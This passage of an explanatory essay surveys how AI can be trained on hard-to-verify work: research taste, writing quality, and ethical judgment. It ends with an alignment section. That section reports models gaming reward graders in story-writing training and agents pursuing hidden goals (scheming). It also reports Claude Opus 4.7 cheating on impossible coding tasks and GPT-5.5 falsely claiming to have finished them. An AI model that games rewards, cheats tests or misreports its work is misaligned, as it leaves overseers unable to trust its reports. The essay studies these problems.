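Leike thinks AI could greatly speed up research even if it never acquires good taste. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. He suggests training models on targeted examples of good taste, letting them try many things and filtering the results, and having them replicate the most interesting ones many times.

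With targeted examples, developers have to decide whose taste to copy. Fan and colleagues asked seven quantum researchers to compare 15 pairs of proposals each, and some disagreed about which proposal in a pair was better. A developer could train on one respected researcher's choices, but the model would also copy that person's blind spots.

Trying many things works best when each attempt takes little time and compute. Kanke's experiments each had at most 45 minutes on one chip, and judges rated nearly half of them sound, valuable and new. That success rate is only as reliable as the judges' ratings. If agents produced 10,000 results and an expert needed an hour to assess each, filtering them would take about five working years. A model would have to do most of the filtering, so it would need the research judgment that filtering was supposed to replace.

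Judging a finished experiment is easier than predicting how it will go, which weakens the objection. In the study of carried-out ideas, reviewers scored the model's ideas much lower when they could see the results than when they had only the proposals. A filter can also discard many results without research taste, for example when the code fails or the gain disappears on hidden data. The remaining task is to decide which of the reliable results matter.

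Repeating an experiment shows whether the result was luck, but it can't fix a badly designed test. The agent studying personas repeated its negative finding on several models of different sizes, but the human authors objected that it had picked the traits it tested by hand, so every repeat had the same flaw.

A reader's comment under Leike's post argues that research judgment can't be checked as a separate step, because an agent makes many small judgments while writing code, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. If copies of one model do the work, the filtering and the repeats, they may all overlook the same thing. Human science has usually corrected such mistakes because different groups make different ones.

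Filtering results one at a time also can't show whether the research as a whole covers the right questions. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research in this way among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers could at least have outside experts examine a random sample of the discarded results, which would catch good work that the filter rejects. The experts could separately list the questions they would have expected someone to try, which might catch questions that the agents never considered.

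## What signal is there for good writing?

A reader can judge a page of prose in a minute or two without running an experiment, so opinions about writing are easy to collect. They are hard to train a model on because readers with different training prefer different pages, and someone who has read one page can't say how they would feel after reading a hundred more like it.

### Ordinary readers and trained writers

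*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the tastes of ordinary readers and trained writers. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Like the writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on passages from each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared AI and human excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

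The paper reports odds ratios, which make its results look more dramatic than they are. For example, it gives a ratio of 8.16 for how strongly the trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model's imitations of style. This is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which is the same as squaring the first number. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74 percent of the time, the two odds are 2.85 and 0.35, and their ratio is about 8. The table converts all the ratios to percentages.

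| Judges | Question | Chose the AI that had only instructions | Chose the AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The two groups disagreed most about the model given only instructions. General readers thought its excerpts were slightly better written than the humans', while trained writers rejected them about three-quarters of the time. A developer who trained on general readers' choices would have had little reason to change that prose.

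Trained writers also agreed with each other far more than general readers did about which excerpt was better written. The trained writers' kappa score for agreement was 0.41 for the first set of pairs and 0.67 for the fine-tuned set. General readers' scores were 0.08 and 0.12, so one reader's choice barely helped predict another's.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on an earlier sample, analysed the reasons judges gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses such differences between readers to explain why studies of AI fiction conflict. Several of the studies it compares found that average readers liked AI writing at least as much as human writing, while studies with literary experts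 found that they preferred human writing.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that trained writers dislike. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the excerpts written from instructions alone and 3 percent of those written after fine-tuning. But clichés explained only about 16 percent of the link between looking like AI and losing the trained writers' votes.

The study shows that a model can learn to imitate an author's sentences from published books, but not that it can write a good story, because the instructions supplied the content and 450 words leave little room for a plot. In addition, the human competitors were early-career writers imitating someone else's voice.

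### Learning from an editor's changes

An editor's changes show a model which phrases needed fixing, while a reader's choice between two bad drafts teaches it little about what is wrong with either. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these to prefer the edited version and to predict the scores.

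They then tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model picked the same text as the human judges, for four of the datasets and overall.

| What the judges compared | Reward model | OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text with human text | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Two human texts | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
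| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| All five datasets | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

When experts preferred a human text to an AI one, GPT-4o agreed only 7.5 percent of the time, so a developer who used it as the grader would have rewarded the habits that experts wanted removed. The reward model corrected this, but perhaps partly by learning to recognise AI prose. A commercial AI detector, which isn't built to judge quality, scored 100 percent on the same comparisons and 65 percent overall. On pairs of human texts, the reward model did no better than o3, so its advantage could shrink as training removes the obvious signs of AI writing. It also predicted the public's votes no better than chance, as one might expect from a model trained on professionals' edits.

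Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each of 100 texts: the first draft, a random AI revision, and the revision that a reward model scored highest out of 20. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55 percent of the time when two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, but 80 percent of the time when they differed by more than three points. The signal is good enough to choose between finished drafts. Using it as a training reward is riskier, because thousands of updates create many more opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors than picking one draft out of 20 does.

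### Training reasoning models to write stories

In 2026 several teams used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write stories. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 prompts reconstructed from published short stories. The model writes five stories for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash scores them on a rubric with six strengths, such as narrative arc and voice, and ten faults, such as clichéd plots and over-explanation.

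The published story joins the group as a sixth member. The grader scores it too, but its score doesn't count towards the group's average. If it beats that average, which it usually does, training pushes the model towards it. This gives the model something better to learn from when its own five stories are all similar. The whole run cost under $500.

In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's and rated them about as highly as stories from a model three times as large. The training stories were at most 4,000 words long, but quality held up on requests for up to 12,000. Rajendhran and colleagues consider length a useful stress test because, if a model has learned only surface tricks, its writing should get much worse over a long story.

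Their model rankings are less convincing. In pairwise comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash ranked GPT-5.4's stories above the published human stories, and the small trained model's just below them. But Gemini 3 Flash had also supplied the training rewards, and GPT-4o's record shows how much a grader model's taste can differ from that of experts.

Models trained on the rubric's strengths produced purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Stories that were too short got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences to find fault with, so the researchers also reduced the reward for stories shorter than requested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties as faults emerge during training. Its creative writing run added a penalty for garbled text at step 15, one for stories that run on through repeated epilogues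 at step 45, and one for sentimental endings that restate the theme at step 50.

It is less clear whether the reasoning itself helps. Leike's guess that fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning has some support from the writing benchmark. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.7 and 46.0 percent on it, close to chance, although o3 did better. *R2-Write* (2026) trains models to find problems in their drafts and revise them. It rewards this process only if the finished text also earns a positive reward, so that a model can't earn reward just by appearing to criticize its own work.

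### Why reward makes prose alike

Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer wistful stories and 40 percent prefer satire. A model that writes wistful stories 60 percent of the time and satire the rest pleases a random reader 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. A model that writes only wistful stories pleases 60 percent. Training on average approval therefore pushes the model to drop satire completely. Even readers who prefer wistful stories would get bored if they had to read a hundred of them, but the reward scores each story separately, so it doesn't measure that boredom.

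In an experiment from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model earned reward when a grader preferred its story to one a person had posted on Reddit. Of the training methods compared, this one produced stories that had the narrowest range of features and were the least like the human stories.

The result appears in commercial models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write a story, 5,000 times each. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. Just over half contained a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in contemporary English novels.

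The models didn't get this from imitating what they had read most. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public, and found that only about 4 percent of the stories from the later stages of training contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3 percent among the example answers the model learned to copy, 8 percent among the preferred answers in its preference data, and 11 percent in its reinforcement learning data. These rising shares fit the idea that training on preferences amplifies a small pattern, but they don't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that lighthouse keepers are a safe choice for models that have learned to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content.

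### How alike are different models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known claim that models are converging. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists. A similarity near 1 means two answers are almost the same. Within a single model, the average similarity of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

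Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for similarity, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than it first appeared.

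Counting the ideas directly avoids having to choose a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether models use the metaphor more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

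### Rewarding variety

Developers can reward variety as well as quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), from a team at Meta and two universities, trains a classifier to recognise when answers differ in meaning, not just wording, and combines this signal with a quality score. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, this produced better and more novel answers than training on quality alone.

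Variety is easy to fake, since a page of gibberish differs from every other story. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore gives credit for variety only to answers that pass a quality threshold for that request, and it also penalizes excessive length and the wrong language. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards stories for using different named people and places. A model can exploit this reward by changing how many names it uses, so one variant adds a penalty to keep the number of names close to the original model's.

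These rewards compare the answers a model writes to the same request in one batch, so a model that always produced the same six very different stories could score well, even though someone who read its stories regularly would get bored.

Changing the prompt takes less work. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to guess what most models would say and do something else. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were good.

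### Does taste have better and worse answers?

Some qualities of writing are much easier to judge than others. A developer can test whether the road-charging memo is clear by asking councillors what it recommends. Once someone points out a contradiction between two pages, others can easily confirm it. Whether the memo suits its purpose depends on what the council asked for. These judgments still take work, but people who disagree about them have evidence to check.

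Originality is harder to judge because it depends on what else has been written, and a grader who sees only one story can't make that comparison. Beauty is even harder to judge. When Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer, reward models and grader models tracked the average rating less well on answers that people disagreed about, so automatic judges are less useful when quality is a matter of taste.

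The trained writers' higher agreement could mean that they see quality that others miss. David Hume gave the classic defence of this idea in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (reproduced at Hume Texts Online). He looked for a rule that could reconcile people's different sentiments, and found it in the joint verdict of good judges, who notice fine details, have practice, have compared many works, are free from prejudice, and have good sense. On this view, a developer should find the best judges and train on what they agree about. The 28 writers are reasonable candidates, since they have practice and the blind comparison removed any prejudice against AI.

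Hume also describes the opposing view, that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's taste can be mistaken. The writers' agreement would then show only that they had similar schooling, and a developer would have no reason to prefer their taste to that of general readers, who are more numerous and buy more books. Hume's argument may also be circular, if the only way to recognise good judges is that they like good writing.

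An experiment could give some evidence on this. If readers from very different literary traditions agreed more as they gained practice, that would support Hume. If each group agreed more within itself but moved away from the others, as the grant panels did after discussion, shared schooling would be the better explanation. Even agreement across traditions wouldn't prove that the readers had found real quality, because practice could give everyone the same bias.

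Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers from the imitation study after the results were in and told them when they had preferred an AI excerpt. Many lost confidence in their judgment, and some decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the text. If they are right, a reward that scores only the text will always miss part of what makes writing good.

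## How can ethical judgment be trained without agreed answers?

Ethical advice can hurt people in a way that disagreement about a story doesn't, so it matters more whether a model gets it right, and what "right" means. Even the memo on charging drivers raises an ethical question, because traffic data can't show whether it is fair to make poorer drivers pay so that other people get shorter journeys.

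### Three different claims

When people call ethics subjective, they may mean that people disagree about it, that nobody can know who is right, or that there is nothing to be right about. These claims don't imply one another. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, even though there was a correct answer. Each claim creates a different problem for a developer.

| Claim | What training could aim at | What remains unsolved |
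|---|---|---|
| People disagree about ethics | The correct answer, learned from the people most likely to know it | Finding those people |
| Nobody can know who is right | The correct answer, through indirect signs such as good reasoning | Showing that the signs lead to the truth |
| There is nothing to be right about | A standard that somebody chooses openly | Deciding who gets to choose |

Disagreement is common even in fields with good checks. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it. Schuster and Kilov (2025) point out in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that ethics has no such test, and that people can't even agree on who the experts are.

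The lack of a decisive test doesn't prove that moral knowledge is impossible. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog notes that we know many things we can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago already looking old.

Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. They can point out that the wrongness of torturing someone for fun seems as certain as almost anything we know. Their opponents reply that evolution and upbringing would have given us such strong feelings whether or not moral facts existed. On views in between, moral facts are facts about what we would value under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed. Bentham's Bulldog thinks an AI would find these facts easier to discover, because we can in principle check what people would care about.

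Even if there are no moral facts, developers could still train a model to avoid factual errors and contradictions in its ethical advice.

### Predicting what people would say

Delphi, a 2021 research system unrelated to the Delphi method for polling experts, uses people's common moral judgments as its standard. It responds to a phrase such as "lying to a friend" with a judgment such as "it's wrong". Its developers trained a language model to match moral judgments from crowdworkers.

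The case for this method rests on an analogy with face recognition. Workers label clear photographs, and the system learns to recognise the same people in photographs too blurred for any human to identify. Schuster and Kilov object that we trust the system on blurred photographs only because somebody can check independently who is in them. Nobody can do that for a hard moral case, so we can't tell whether the system has extended a sound pattern or a prejudice. If most workers wrongly believed that drivers should endanger the old to protect the young, training on more labels would only reinforce the mistake.

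Delphi also generalized poorly. It judged torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it. It approved of genocide "if it creates jobs".

Newer models make fewer such blunders, but they still predict people's verdicts imprecisely. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and an older model predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. Correlation can't detect this exaggeration, since predictions of 1, 3 and 5 correlate perfectly with ratings of 2, 3 and 4. Using correlation as the training reward would therefore not correct it.

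### Writing the principles down

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces most human labels with a list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, the model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, revises its answers to fit the principles, and trains on the revised versions. In the second stage, a grader model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human choices would. The standard is therefore the constitution as the grader interprets it.

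Anyone can read and criticise a constitution, which is hard to do with thousands of separate labels. But a principle such as "be fair" leaves the grader to decide what fairness requires, just as a vague rubric criterion does. Somebody also has to choose the principles, and Schuster and Kilov quote Anthropic's 2023 admission that "after all, we wrote the constitution ourselves."

For its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They contributed 1,127 statements, cast 38,252 votes, and agreed about most of the statements. But the votes also revealed two groups that disagreed over, for example, whether the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The reward works as in ordinary Constitutional AI, except that the principles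 come from the public.

Schuster and Kilov argue that voting on principles doesn't make a model's decisions legitimate. Suppose the public approves both of those disputed principles and a developer trains a model on them to advise judges. The model then recommends long sentences for minor drug offences because training has taught it to put the common good first, a weighting that no voter chose or could have foreseen.

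This may be too strict, since voters rarely foresee how courts will apply a law either. But people can read a court's reasons and appeal. Schuster and Kilov similarly propose that AI systems operate under indirect democratic oversight, as public health officials do, and give reasons that people can contest. Those reasons would also have to be the ones that produced the decision, which is hard to confirm in a language model.

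### Presenting more than one view

A developer can also train a model not to settle on a single verdict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways to do this, one of them named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. The last column of the table gives a simple reward for each.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | A possible reward |
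|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Share of the reasonable answers that the response covers |
| Steerable | Adopts a perspective that somebody specifies | How faithfully the response follows that perspective |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Closeness to survey results |

If 60 percent of residents think the road charge is fair, a distributional model would call it fair 60 percent of the time. That could be useful for simulating a survey, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two sets of survey questions that researchers use to test this. But it is a poor way to advise a council, which would get an answer chosen by chance. If there is a fact about fairness, rewarding the model for matching public opinion also trains it to be wrong as often as the public is.

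Overton pluralism makes most sense if nobody can know who is right. An earlier system produced it by having several models represent different communities and another model summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce the range of views by itself. Both approaches require someone to decide which views are reasonable, which is also an ethical judgment. A reward for coverage would also give the maximum score to a response that spent one bland sentence on each of five views.

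Steerable pluralism avoids choosing among ethical views, because an organisation such as a hospital or a council can specify its own. However, it is hard to check that the model has really adopted that view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow different organisations' decision policies. In one domain, models reached the right decision about equally often, even though their reasoning fitted the policy to very different degrees. A reward based only on decisions would therefore have scored them about equally.

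### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas without requiring a particular verdict. Its 1,000 dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for an essential feature.

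Rubrics like these could still favour one side of a dilemma. To test this, the researchers had one group of experts write high-quality reasoning for one conclusion in 30 cases, and another group write it for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The table shows the average scores of 14 models from 2025. The scores are for the models' intermediate reasoning, or for a summary of it where the developer hides the original.

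| What the criteria cover | Average share of criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 47.9% |
| Helping the person find a way forward | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |

The models seem much better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations, but some of the 81.1 percent may come from criteria that describe faults. A model meets such a criterion by not committing the fault, so even an empty response would get credit.

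MoReBench scores showed little correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning, or with a measure of user preference (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). This is at most weak evidence against Amodei's hope that skill at checkable tasks will carry over, because with only 14 models even a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation above 0.6.

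In all five model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one, probably because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

MoReBench is a test, and using it as a reward would probably make the length problem worse. Fewer than one in ten of its criteria describe a fault, so a model could raise its reward by listing more considerations, as Mahmoud and colleagues' model did with medical advice. Training the reasoning might not improve the advice much either, because models' reasoning scores and final-answer scores were only moderately correlated (0.47 after adjusting for length, 0.21 before).

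Grading the reasoning also leaves open the choice among ethical theories. On a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the researchers told models to reason within a named theory. Models scored 65.9 percent on Kant's duty-based ethics, 64.8 percent on utilitarianism (which judges acts by their effects on overall happiness), and 58.0 percent on Aristotle's virtue ethics. A user who asks a model to reason like Aristotle may therefore get weaker advice than one who asks it to reason like Kant.

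### Why approval is weak evidence

Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

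GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 only dilemmas published after its release. Readers who didn't know the source found its advice about as useful as Appiah's, and preferred it 57 percent of the time when they had to choose. Eleven experts from a panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5 percent of the time. With so few people, that is too close to even to show a preference.

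Approval of this kind is weak evidence that the advice is morally good, because many other things affect it. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed readers both answers. Readers preferred Appiah's advice 53.2 percent of the time when labels identified the source, and 46.3 percent of the time when the same advice was unlabeled.

Style can also affect how people judge moral advice. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without telling them the source. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.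 Terwiesch told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

A reader who sees one well-written answer also can't tell whether rewording the question would have changed it. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people do, and had a yes–no bias that people don't have.

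Blind ratings by careful experts would reduce the effects of labels and style. But the ratings would still measure what the experts approve of, and experts can share a moral mistake.

### Training for coherence

Rewarding consistent advice would also help correct a model that changes its moral verdict when the labels change. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), extends the search for consistency to a person's whole moral outlook. You start with the moral judgments you are most confident about, look for principles that explain them, and revise whichever is less convincing when a judgment and a principle conflict.

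Suppose a council believes that people should pay for the harm they cause, a principle that supports charging drivers for congestion. The council is also sure it would be wrong to charge a nurse who drives to a night shift when no buses run. It could revise the principle so that people pay only for harm they could reasonably have avoided, then test the new version on other cases, such as noise from a hospital's generators. If the new principle leads to a verdict the council can't accept, the council must either revise the principle again or change its mind about the case.

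A developer could turn part of this into a reward. One copy of a model reads people's considered verdicts on 50 cases and writes principles to explain them. A second copy sees only the principles and judges 50 new cases. The reward is the share of its verdicts that match people's considered ones. An empty principle such as "do what is best" would score low because it gives the second copy no guidance. The second copy may already know what people tend to say, so the developer would have to subtract the score it gets without any principles.

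This reward treats people's verdicts as fixed, whereas Rawls allows people to revise them. A developer could let the model reject verdicts that conflict with its principles, but the model could then reach perfect coherence by rejecting all of them. The reward would need a penalty for rejecting verdicts that people hold with great confidence.

Even without such tricks, a coherent view can be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog argues that careful reflection may make AI systems' beliefs consistent without correcting mistaken starting points. Somebody who thinks that only residents of their own city matter can apply that view consistently to every case. Rawls reduces this danger by starting only from judgments that people make calmly and without a personal stake, and by comparing rival theories. But people with different starting points could still reach different coherent views.

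How serious this problem is depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, as moral realists believe, at most one of two conflicting views can be right, and a view's coherence is only evidence that it is true. If moral truth instead consists of what people would accept after full reflection, an ideal version of the procedure can't go wrong in the same way, but a developer's imitation of it could.

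### When neither option is better

Rewards are numbers, so given any two, either one is larger or they are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues in *Aligning AI with Human Values* that the values of options don't always compare this way.

Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in computer science may find that neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice. It usually doesn't, so they aren't equal. But people compare careers sensibly all the time, so the two can be compared. Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning they differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of overall value.

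She argues against two simpler explanations. The first is that we don't know enough about the options. But you can know exactly how two teas taste to you and find neither tastier, even after one is slightly improved. The second is that words like "better" are vague. If that were the problem, we could choose a more precise definition or even flip a coin, and nobody should decide a child's foster care that way. A sceptic could reply that we may be unable to detect small differences even in our own tastes, and that flipping a coin about a child seems wrong mainly because it treats the child carelessly.

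If Chang is right, a single reward can't represent these choices. If options A and B have the same reward, any improvement that raises A's reward, however small, puts A ahead of B. One alternative is to score each option with a range, say 4 to 8 for A and 5 to 7 for B, and treat options as on a par when their ranges overlap. A and B then remain on a par after a slight improvement to A.

Chang proposes that a machine should pass hard cases to people. In her example, a hiring system finds that its two top candidates are on a par, one more productive and the other more creative. The hiring committee commits to productivity, so the system raises the weight on productivity just enough to put the first candidate ahead and uses the new weight in later rankings. Chang thinks that predicting the committee's decision would not be enough, because the committee gains its new reason to favour productivity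 by committing to it. She also thinks a system that recognises hard cases could be useful even if parity is the wrong explanation for them.

A model rewarded for spotting hard cases might learn to call every case hard. Two Claude models in the MoReBench study already had a mild form of this problem, satisfying only 32 and 39 percent of the criteria for helpfulness and often recommending a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Training would therefore need to include clear cases in which passing the decision back to people is not rewarded.

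### Strong in mathematics, weak in philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that AI could become very good at checkable work while remaining bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. He argues that training requires either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy offers neither. We also don't understand how philosophers make progress, so we don't know what to reward. AI systems might then help people gain great power without helping them decide how to use it.

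In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai adds that training a model to serve human values could distort its philosophical reasoning, leading it to hold a position because of its training rather than the arguments for it. A model that took moral uncertainty seriously might conclude that it shouldn't simply do what people want. Training could suppress that reasoning and might leave the model convinced that there are no moral facts, because that belief fits most easily with always deferring to people.

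Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution never selected humans for philosophical skill, but they gained some as a side effect of general intelligence, and AI systems might too. MoReBench's correlations are too uncertain to show whether this is happening.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of whether the philosophers agree with the answers, and developers train the AIs to do better. The trained AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. Every step relies on philosophy being easier to judge than to produce, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is generally true. But if good reasoning can support opposite conclusions, as MoReBench's experts showed in 30 dilemmas, each generation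 could argue better without getting closer to the truth.

Another plan, from the AI researcher Carl Shulman, uses checkable tasks to choose among AIs. Developers build several systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They then ask the philosophical questions of whichever system does best at mathematics, science and forecasting. This is the most direct answer to Dai, because it uses feedback from fields that have plenty of it. It would work well against general faults such as overconfidence.

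This approach would work less well where ethical judgment depends on something that the checkable tasks don't test. Two systems might forecast elections equally well and differ only in how much weight they give to the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Their forecasting records would give no reason to prefer one system's ethical advice. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting answers that different systems converge on, but systems trained on much the same human writing may share mistakes, as grader models do.

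## Are hard-to-verify tasks the main bottleneck for alignment and for transformative AI?

A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, so speeding up the other steps barely helps. Hard-to-verify tasks could be the bottleneck for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They could also be the bottleneck for transformative AI, which would change the economy or the pace of science as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They could limit one but not the other, and it would be worrying if AI transformed the economy while nobody could reliably check alignment research.

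### Why a safety estimate could be wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis and colleagues examine a leading plan for aligning very capable AI, in which AI agents take over more and more of the research and each generation helps to show that the next one is safe. Every round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

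Alignment is hard to measure because nobody can safely give a very capable agent the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts what the agent would do in the real situation, and people may be systematically bad at that.

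The next step is to combine the evidence, but studies by similar agents tend to make the same errors. In one of the paper's examples, ten studies suggest that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and each study would always clear a harmless agent and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the agent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, every study clears every agent. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, and a hundred more studies using the same theory would hardly lower it.

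Individual studies will also contain errors that reviewers miss, because training on human approval doesn't remove them. Agents make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model taking it can tell it is being tested. They also produce research faster than people can read it. If agents later design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

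Other sciences recover from their errors because later experiments expose them, but in alignment, a false safety estimate could go unnoticed until a misaligned system is released.

Some of these premises have better support than others. The paper cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 percent of attempts. But the developers could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is still a prediction.

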